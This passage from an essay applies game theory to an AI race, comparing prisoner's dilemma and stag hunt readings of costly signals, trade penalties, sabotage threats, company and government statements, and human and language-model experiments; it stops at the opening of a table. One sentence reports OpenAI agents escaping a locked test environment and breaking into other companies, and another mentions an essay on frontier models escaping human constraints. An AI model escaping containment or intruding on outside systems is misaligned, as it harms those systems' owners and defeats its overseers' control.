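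A simple example shows why that condition matters. Suppose A gets 2 from mutual racing and 4 from racing alone. Mutual restraint gives A 5 if it is trustworthy and 3 if it is untrustworthy. B will hold back only if a concession from A first convinces it that A is trustworthy. If B is convinced, a trustworthy A gains 3 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint, while an untrustworthy A gains 2 by racing while B holds back. A concession that lowers A's payoff by 2.5 is therefore worth making only if A is trustworthy, so B can believe it. Both types would make a concession that lowered A's payoff by 1, so B would learn nothing from it, and neither type would make one that lowered it by 4.

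Now suppose that racing alone is worth 6 to the untrustworthy type, perhaps because it expects AI to give it a decisive military lead. It would gain 4 by winning B's trust, more than a trustworthy A would gain, so it would make any concession that a trustworthy A would make. Costly signals therefore work less well the more an untrustworthy state could gain from a rival's restraint. They may be more useful for reassuring a rival about a modest slowdown than about a ban on a technology that either side thinks could decide a war.

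The temporary pause that Irving proposed for AI companies could be a signal of this kind, because a company that paused would lose some ground. The pause would reveal less about a company's intentions if a company that meant to exploit its rivals' restraint would also accept that loss.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in the laboratory and, in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, report strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. This is evidence that people respond to costly signals roughly as Kydd expected, but participants who misjudged a partner's signal stood to lose only a small sum.

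Openness is another way to reassure a rival, but it can backfire. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that may have built weapons of mass destruction and a major power deciding whether to attack it. A fearful power would attack if it knew that the country was armed, while a greedy one would attack if it knew that the country was unarmed. If the small country does not know which kind of power it faces, keeping secret whether it is armed may deter both, whereas compulsory inspections would expose it to attack by one or the other. Similarly, a state that revealed the weakness of its AI programme could calm a rival that feared losing the race but encourage one that hoped to win it.

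### Is it enough to know each other's preferences?

The laboratory results count against Stein's claim in its general form. Participants knew both players' payoffs, and mutual restraint was best for both, but without messages they reached it only 2% of the time in one of Clark and colleagues' games and 5.5% in the other. One possible defence of Stein is that money payments do not fully capture what participants want, since people often care about more than their own earnings. Ellingsen and Östling raise this as a general problem with such experiments. But a player would need fairly unusual motives to prefer 900 points for themselves and nothing for their partner over 1,000 points each.

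Ellingsen and Östling also describe a game in which knowing the other player's preferences should be enough to secure cooperation. The first player can take a safe 10, or choose a risky option that pays 11 if the second player cooperates and 0 otherwise. The second player does better by cooperating whatever the first one does, so the first should take the risk if it is certain that the second is rational. But it risks losing 10 to gain 1, so it has to be about 91% sure that the second player will not make a mistake. Ellingsen and Östling expect many people to choose the safe option, and think a message from the second player would help by reducing this doubt. Between governments, a misinformed leader or a change of government could raise the same doubt, even if both countries' interests were clear.

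Stein's claim is more plausible when restraint requires little trust. In Dal Bó and colleagues' easiest game, which required 24% trust, 97% of participants ended up choosing restraint without communicating. Stein's own example, the extradition of criminals, is probably of this kind. Governments that believed they could lose their security by holding back alone on AI would also need good evidence of what the other was doing, or protection in case they were wrong.

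## Can an agreement turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt?

Reassurance alone cannot stop a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences from racing. But in the standard prisoner's dilemma, the two sides choose once and nothing happens afterward to the one that races. If a lone racer can expect retaliation, lost trade or sabotage, then T, the payoff from racing alone, falls. If a state that holds back gets something in return, restraint is worth more. Once T is below R, the payoff when both sides hold back, the game can become a stag hunt.

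### Repeated choices

Suppose that two governments choose between restraint and racing in every period, with no last period in sight. Each can adopt one of two plans. The first is the grim trigger from RAND's repeated model: restraint until the other races, then racing forever. The second is to race in every period. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a government gives to a payoff that is one period away. (In Fearon's model, the same letter stood for the detection lag.)

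If both adopt the first plan, each gets R in every period, which is worth R / (1 − d) in total. A government that always races against the first plan gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + dP / (1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, or

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein gives the same condition for tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in his simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, d must be at least 0.5, so a government must care at least half as much about the next period as about this one.

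If the other side needs k periods to discover a breach and respond, the cheat collects T for k periods instead of one. The condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

which is Fearon's condition for an enforceable deal, written for separate periods. With d = 0.9, the lag can be at most six periods, because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and 0.9 to the seventh is 0.48.

Repetition does not make restraint certain, because always racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. The table treats the choice between the two plans as a single game, with payoffs totaled over all periods and d = 0.9.

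| Detection lag | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 14.0 | 30 | 10 | 9.0 | Stag hunt | 6% |
| 3 periods | 20.8 | 30 | 10 | 7.3 | Stag hunt | 23% |
| 6 periods | 28.7 | 30 | 10 | 5.3 | Stag hunt | 79% |
| 7 periods | 30.9 | 30 | 10 | 4.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |

A longer lag therefore makes restraint harder well before it makes it impossible. With a lag of six periods, an agreement could still hold, but each government would have to be almost 80% sure that the other meant to keep it.

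Stein points out that the payoff from holding back alone (S) does not appear in the condition on d, however bad that payoff is. But S does affect how much trust the governments need. If S were −20 per period instead of 0, the trust required with a one-period lag would rise from 6% to 57%. A state that a single betrayal could ruin may be unable to risk the first act of restraint, even if it values the future highly.

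### Would a decisive lead end the game?

Stein doubts that states can rely on repetition to sustain cooperation, because states can disappear and their leaders know it. If both sides know which period is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that period, so both race. Knowing this, they also race in the period before it, and so on back to the first.

An unknown end date does less damage to an agreement than a known one, but cheating must still be detected sooner than if there were no end date for the agreement to survive, as in RAND's repeated model.

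The problem is worse if one side can win for good. In an appendix, Stein considers a cheat that gets T in the first period, then P during n periods of open competition, and then T forever because the other side has been driven out. Conditional restraint is now at least as good only if

d − dⁿ⁺¹ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With Axelrod's payoffs and n = 8, this is true only for discount factors between about 0.50 and 0.90. A government that cares little about the future cheats for the immediate gain, while one that cares a lot cheats to be left without a rival. At a discount factor of 0.99, restraint is worthwhile only if the rival could survive at least 70 periods of racing. Fearon found that a long future can delay agreement on terms, and here it can also give a state a reason to break the agreement.

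A single period with unusually high stakes can have a similar effect. With d = 0.9 and a lag of one period, continued restraint is worth 30, and the race that follows a breach is worth 9. A government would therefore cheat if a coming breakthrough made racing alone worth more than 21 in that period. Stein adds that cooperation may break down even if the tempted side would have resisted, because the other side may anticipate the temptation and defect first to protect itself.

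An AI lead would end the game if it allowed one state to disarm the other, and the promise of future cooperation would then give states little reason to cooperate as that point approached. If the lead brought only higher profits or somewhat better weapons, the other state could still retaliate for years. Fearon doubts that AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, which is a reason to expect this more limited lead. But governments act on what they expect, and their expectations can be wrong. Stein remarks that states may cooperate because they wrongly believe that all of them will last forever. A government that wrongly expected a decisive AI lead could make the opposite mistake and give up an agreement that would have lasted.

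### Penalties and minimum membership

No authority above both states exists to fine every racer. If one did, a fine of 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 would lower T to 2.5 and P to 0.5. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, so the game would be harmony. Without such an authority, the penalty has to come from other states, and a state that is also racing has little reason to punish its rival for racing.

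Suppose instead that the two states stop trading with each other if one races and the other holds back, and that each loses L as a result. T becomes 4 − L and S becomes 1 − L, while R and P stay the same. Any L above 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But the penalty also hurts the state that imposes it, and the trust required is

1/2 + 1/(2L)

The trust needed is 75% if L is 2 and 55% if L is 10. It stays above 50% however large the loss of trade, so mutual racing remains the risk-dominant equilibrium. If only the racer suffered the loss, a loss of 5 would lower the trust needed to 20%.

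In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) reach a similar result for many countries. In their model, members of an agreement contribute to a public good, such as a stable climate, and put tariffs on countries that stay out. If outsiders cannot retaliate, the game may be a prisoner's dilemma, chicken, a stag hunt or one in which every country wants to join. If they can retaliate, only the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are possible, and in the stag hunt the good equilibrium is never risk-dominant. Barrett and Dannenberg consider retaliation the realistic assumption, because a country cannot credibly promise not to respond to tariffs.

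Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, still thinks this kind of transformation is the most promising way to protect the environment. His 2016 article *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* distinguishes between treaties that urge states to act in their collective interest, treaties that lead members to punish free riders, and a few that coordinate what states do. Unlike Stein, who uses "coordination" more narrowly, Barrett uses it for games like the stag hunt, in which a country wants to take part once enough others do. In *The Paris Agreement* (2016), he wrote that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". He objected that climate negotiators had repeatedly treated their problem as a prisoner's dilemma and then relied on voluntary contributions.

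The difference makes sense because punishing a free rider usually requires a country to accept a loss now for a benefit that it shares with everyone else, so it is tempted to leave the punishment to others. In a stag hunt with enough members, by contrast, joining is already each country's best choice.

Barrett's main example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals such as CFCs. The treaty bans trade in CFCs between members and non-members. An outsider loses little from the ban when few countries belong, but it loses more of its trading partners as others join, until it does better to join as well. Barrett and Dannenberg call this a tipping point and say the treaty's minimum membership was set with it in mind. They cite a study by Ulrich Wagner in which early adoption by some countries caused others to follow. CFCs also warm the climate,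 and according to Barrett's 2016 slides, the treaty cut greenhouse gas emissions by four to five times the amount that the Kyoto Protocol aimed for and failed to achieve.

A minimum membership also protects the first countries to sign. Suppose an AI treaty binds nobody until both the United States and China have joined. If only one signs, both continue to race and get P, so a state can sign first without risking S. *Earth stewardship*, a 2022 paper on environmental policy, argues that if each country preferred to do its part whenever a majority did, the climate problem would change from a prisoner's dilemma into one of coordination. But a rule about when a treaty takes effect does not create that preference, and a member whose T is still above R will be as tempted to cheat as before.

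Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, distinguishes enforcing participation from enforcing compliance, and warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A trade ban on outsiders helps enforce participation but doesn't stop a member from secretly breaking the rules, which is the greater worry with AI if progress is hard to see. The number of parties is also less favourable than it was for ozone. A large group of members can isolate one outsider, but two leading states have no such majority. Other countries could help form one if they controlled something both leaders needed.

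Barrett and Dannenberg also tested in the laboratory whether people would choose to link trade to a public good. In one version, a single vote made the whole group play the linked game. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it reached the tipping point. Groups tried the link more often in the first version but were less likely to cooperate successfully. The second version produced better results overall, although groups sometimes failed to adopt the link. An AI treaty with a high entry threshold would probably face the same trade-off, since it would be safer to join but less likely to take effect.

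### Sabotage as a threat

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher penalty in 2025. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after nuclear strategy's mutual assured destruction, states respond to a rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI by sabotaging the project. They might use covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Their proposal makes a rival's attack, which Katzke and Futerman counted among the dangers of racing, a deliberate policy for preventing a race.

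In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Suppose a state that holds back can attack a lone racer's project with a 50% chance of stopping it. The racer gets 1 instead of 4 if the attack succeeds, so T falls to an average of 2.5. The attacker gets 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, minus 0.5 either way for the effort and the risk of retaliation, so S rises to an average of 1.5. The game is now a stag hunt in which each state needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will hold back. Successful sabotage and a trade ban that hurts both sides both lower T, but sabotage protects a cautious state more because it raises S, while the ban lowers it.

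This depends on whether the state would really attack. In the example it would, because attacking is worth 1.5 and doing nothing is worth 1. If the risk of war reduced the value of attacking to less than 1, the state would do better to accept its rival's lead. The rival could foresee this, so T would return to 4 and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons.

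Stein discusses a similar problem, game theorist Reinhard Selten's "chain store paradox." A company with shops in many towns threatens a price war against any competitor that opens nearby. Once a competitor has opened, a price war hurts the company too, so by strict reasoning it should never start one. Selten still thought it plausible that the company would fight the first few competitors to deter the rest. A state might likewise sabotage a rival's early project to establish a reputation. But a state that has only one serious rival and expects only one decisive project has few future challengers to deter.

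Fear can make the threat of sabotage more believable. Stein argues that states facing a certain loss often gamble, even against long odds. In 1941, Japan's leaders knew that the United States would win a long war if it fully mobilised. They attacked anyway, because otherwise their position would keep deteriorating under an American oil embargo. A laggard that expected to lose its independence when its rival finished might well take a similar risk. But by the same argument, a state that races because it fears defeat is harder to deter than one that races for gain. Threatening sabotage may therefore be least effective against frightened states that would keep an agreement if they trusted it.

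In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) presents sabotage as the problem instead of the remedy. He models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition stronger and the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds cumulative risks, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

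Root's result for repeated play looks like the opposite of the one derived earlier, but the two are compatible if each period is a step towards a prize that ends the contest, as in Stein's appendix, rather than a separate round of the same game. More periods then give each side more chances to damage the other before the contest ends.

The more important difference is when states use sabotage. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account, states sabotage a rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance, so a state can avoid sabotage by holding back. In Root's basic model, states are tempted to sabotage a rival even without such a bid, and a state that expects to be sabotaged anyway gains no protection from restraint. The threat of sabotage produces a stag hunt only if each side can recognise an aggressive project, can stop it in time without starting a wider war, and leaves a compliant rival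 alone. If they cannot trust each other to do the last of these, they face a second prisoner's dilemma over sabotage and would need an agreement on that too.

### Sharing discoveries with the laggard

A leader could also reward its rival for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader would be willing to do this. They model two states that decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research may produce a discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and has some chance of leading to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the competition. The first state to reach it receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

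In the agreement that Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard starts research or the leader stops sharing, the agreement ends for good and they go back to competing. While the agreement holds, the leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

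Money would not work as well as shared knowledge. If the leader paid the laggard a little in each period, the leader would eventually be too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to race. The leader would then stop paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise.

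Whether an agreement holds depends partly on the size of the gap. If ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, sometimes without receiving anything. If they bring larger benefits, it may continue its research even with no real hope of the final prize. A leader with a huge lead then has little reason to share, while a laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the agreement works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard breaks it, and with a gap of three or more, the leader does. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap works. Higher stakes in the final contest can help, because they make a leader more eager to remove even a fairly distant competitor.

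The model first assumes that each state knows everything the other does, but Stafford and Trager find that some agreements survive without perfect monitoring. They suggest that a little cheating by the laggard could even help, because it would make the laggard more willing to sign without alarming the leader. Large-scale cheating would probably require visible hiring and purchases, but that is less reassuring if a small secret project could make the decisive discovery.

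Stafford and Trager's historical precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also contributed to this restraint, and that critics think the civilian assistance spread weapons technology. The same objection applies to AI, because knowledge useful for ordinary products may also help a state build the system it has promised not to build.

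When the terms suit both sides, the situation resembles a stag hunt, because each side prefers to keep the agreement if the other does, and both race if it fails. But the agreement restrains only the laggard. The leader continues towards the breakthrough and may still cause accidents on the way, so the agreement can remedy a dangerous competition but not a technology that would be dangerous even in one state's hands. The laggard must also accept defeat in the final contest in return for benefits along the way. In the model, a laggard that is far enough behind accepts, because its only alternative is a race it will almost certainly lose. A real laggard might also be able to sabotage the leader's project, and the leader would then have to offer at least as much as the laggard expected to gain from sabotage.

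## What shows which game governments and companies are playing?

Nobody outside a government or a company can observe how it ranks mutual restraint against racing alone. In their 1987 review of research on regimes, Haggard and Simmons called specifying preferences the greatest difficulty in applying game theory to relations between states. "Deciding what the game is may be as difficult as solving it," they wrote. An analyst has to consider economic and technological conditions, domestic politics and the rules under which the states deal with each other. The analyst also needs to know the strength of each side's preferences as well as their order.

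Haggard and Simmons pointed out that it is tempting to fill in a game's payoffs after seeing the outcome. Someone who sees two states racing infers that racing is each state's dominant strategy, writes down the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and then uses those payoffs to explain the race. Such an explanation could not have turned out wrong, so it has no predictive value.

They also point out that the game may change while the parties negotiate, because each side bargains to change how the other ranks the outcomes. The head of an AI company who warns against racing may be stating a preference or trying to change someone else's.

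### What would count as evidence?

The best question to ask a competitor is still what it would do if it were sure the others had stopped. It has the preferences of a stag hunt only if it would then stop too, but would race without that assurance.

Most public statements don't show whether a competitor is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. "We cannot stop alone" places P above S, as do the warnings about a US pause, and that ranking fits a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. "Everyone would be better off if we all slowed down" places R above P, which rules out only deadlock. Distinguishing the other two would require a competitor to reveal whether it would hold back even if it could race undetected.

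A request for inspections doesn't show which game a company is playing either. A company with stag hunt preferences wants inspections because it fears that its rivals will race, but a company with prisoner's dilemma preferences may also want them, because it knows that everyone, including itself, would otherwise cheat.

### What have the companies said?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, which places racing alongside the others (P) above slowing down alone (S). They also thought that society might need the option to buy time, so they could imagine circumstances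 in which mutual restraint (R) would be better than everyone racing (P).

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the signatories want the ability to brake if necessary, though they disagree among themselves. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi collected some of their explanations in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so all must coordinate to slow down. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared a race that every nation loses. Another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. In these remarks, none of them says what their company would do if its rivals had already stopped.

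The signatories were also a small minority of the staff at their companies. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, according to a count reproduced by thezvi that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. But *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. According to Axios, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that pacing AI as it becomes more capable was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

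On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow down. Days earlier, a researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei on the day his essay came out (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him, according to a December article in Axios, *AI leaders beg*.

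This agreement is fairly good evidence that the heads of these companies prefer some form of mutual slowdown to an unrestricted race. It may also have made that preference common knowledge, which helps in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing the July statement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November essay, shows that the game depends on the form of restraint. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He rejected a general pause partly because he feared authoritarian states would build AI first, which is an argument against holding back alone. But a pause would delay the technology's benefits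 even if every country joined. If he gives those benefits enough weight, he prefers an unrestricted race to a universal pause, which is a deadlock, while still preferring a mutual pace limit to that race.

### Are the offers sincere?

A company that wants to race while its rivals hold back has good reason to join a call for all companies to hold back. In laboratory games, players in that position often promised restraint and then broke the promise. An offer of restraint is more convincing if making it requires the company to give up something that an insincere company would keep.

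Amodei's proposal would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and a company planning to race in secret would not welcome evaluators on its premises. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules made for it to its own advantage. If new rules burden small competitors more than large ones, a leading company could support them for profit, even if it saw no danger. A company that is behind could also welcome a slowdown, to gain time to catch up. Support for common rules is therefore weak evidence of stag hunt preferences unless the rules would hurt the company.

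What companies do without an agreement is harder to fake. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI evidently preferred a short pause to pressing on, even with no promise from its rivals. But this is weak evidence about longer restraint, because a company might stop to fix a known fault and still want to outpace its competitors afterwards.

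A statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) suggests a more demanding test. It called on all the leading laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", negotiated jointly and independently verifiable by third parties. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government became involved. A company that worked seriously on terms it could not later evade would reveal something about its preferences. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory of the July statement, listed antitrust problems among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

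### What have the governments said?

Companies' preferences do not determine which game states are playing. A government may want restraint even if its companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, and an agreement among American companies could not bind China.

President Trump's remarks on AI varied during the autumn. In September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to the Times of Israel. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

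The first of the November remarks concerns the danger of holding back while China races, so it fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The second sounds more like deadlock, but that remark is not conclusive, because a president can oppose regulation at home and still prefer that both countries hold back. It is still unclear what the United States would do if China verifiably stopped.

Financial stakes could also push an American government towards deadlock. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. If a slowdown lowered share prices, Americans would lose wealth even if China slowed down too. That loss would lower R, whereas the usual warning about China concerns only S. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes the companies' agreement as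 rare but sees other forces still pushing for acceleration.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Given the journal's standing, the essay is worth taking seriously as a sign of what senior officials may read and discuss, but it is not an offer from the government.

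Fear of losing control would lower T, the payoff from racing alone, if Chinese leaders thought their own systems were as dangerous as American ones. If they thought only foreign systems were dangerous, the same fear could give them a reason to race. The Chinese experts quoted earlier, who saw American calls for a slowdown as containment, would probably doubt that any American offer was sincere. The two governments' statements therefore show that both have considered the danger, but not how either ranks R and T.

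### How do people behave in an experimental race?

In an experiment, the payoffs are known because the experimenter can set them. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

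The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only winners, including tied ones, could suffer a setback that took away everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players also got points in each round: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they differed. A single round by itself is therefore a deadlock, because being unsafe gives a player more points whatever the other does, and both get more when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

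The race as a whole is a different game. Suppose each player must be always safe or always unsafe, and the race lasts nine rounds, its average length. If both are safe, each gets half the prize plus nine points, so R = 59. With a maximum risk of m, the other payoffs are T = 121.6(1 − m), P = 68(1 − m) and S = 5.4. The race is a deadlock when m is below about 13%, a prisoner's dilemma between 13% and 51%, a stag hunt between 51% and 92%, and harmony above that. The last column of the table shows the average share of unsafe choices from the second round on.

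| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed for restraint | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | – | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

Behaviour varied much less than the payoffs did. Between the second and third rows, the trust needed for restraint falls from 68% to 3%, yet participants chose the unsafe option equally often. From these choices alone, an observer could hardly have distinguished the deadlock from either stag hunt.

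The classification also depends on which strategies the analyst allows. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always being safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can be unsafe once, gain half a step, and win with little danger. At 60% risk, all the equilibria involve racing. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. The middle row is therefore a stag hunt if the players commit to a policy for the whole race, but not if they can change course every round.

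Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, and more unsafe choices from people who liked gambling. They found neither. In a later, exploratory analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. People would behave this way in a stag hunt, but players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma often copy their partners too.

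The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant only in the analysis that also took account of the player's first move (p = 0.048). In the estimates for players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were instead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

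The experiment is reasonable evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, even when a winner could lose everything. It is only weak evidence about national leaders, because the prize was small, the participants could not talk, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both sides. Every participant also had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without one.

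### What can language models add?

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves did not match the human ones. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while several models used only two or three.

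Claude Opus 5 came closest to making the choices the payoffs favored. It chose the unsafe option in almost every round when the risk was lowest and in almost none when it was highest. Other models responded more to the instructions around the game. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human participants' measured risk attitudes were almost unrelated to how they played.

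A model may also play the game without understanding it. When Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison. Even so, a government that used language models to rehearse a rival's decisions could easily learn more about its own prompts than about the rival.

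In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented dilemmas about AI dangers. They began with 1,612 entries in a public catalogue of AI risks and used GPT-5.1 to identify which of six simple games could describe each one. It classified 604 entries as involving strategic choices by several parties, and matched those to an average of three games each. The multiple matches illustrate Haggard and Simmons's problem, since a short description of a danger rarely determines the players' preferences.

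GPT-5.1 then wrote a separate story for each game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The story is a prisoner's dilemma because the minister describes accelerating while the rival holds back as "my best outcome". Changing only that ranking would make it a stag hunt.

Each model played against itself. The figures give the share of choices that served the two players' joint interest.

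| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% |

On average, the models cooperated more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, as theory suggests, and Gemini 3 Flash showed this pattern strongly. But five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player never does better by cooperating. Someone who tried to infer the game from those five models' choices would have mistaken one game for the other.

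The models' choices also depended on how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points. When they showed only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. The benchmark did not test people, but if officials respond similarly, an adviser who presents an AI race as a table of payoffs could make racing more likely.

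These results matter most for AI agents that negotiate or act on someone's behalf. They are weak evidence about political leaders. None of the models was among the strongest by December 2026.

### Simulation games

Role-playing exercises come closer to the decisions that leaders face, because participants can negotiate, spy on one another and break agreements. In the best-known one, Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined AI progress. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games. Recurring themes included international agreements and doubts about whether they would hold.

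This fits a stag hunt in which the players don't trust one another, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma in which they agree and are then tempted to cheat. The organisers could distinguish the two by secretly telling a team that its rivals had really stopped, and seeing whether it carried on. But the designers decide how dangerous AI is in the game and how much the winner gains, so the result would still depend on estimates that real governments have to make for themselves.

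## What would an AI agreement need under each diagnosis?

Governments may have to write an agreement on AI before they know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit frontier training by barring developers in both countries from using more than a set number of arithmetic operations, the usual measure of computation, to train a model. The same clauses would serve different purposes in the two games.

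| Part of the agreement | Job in a prisoner's dilemma | Job in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
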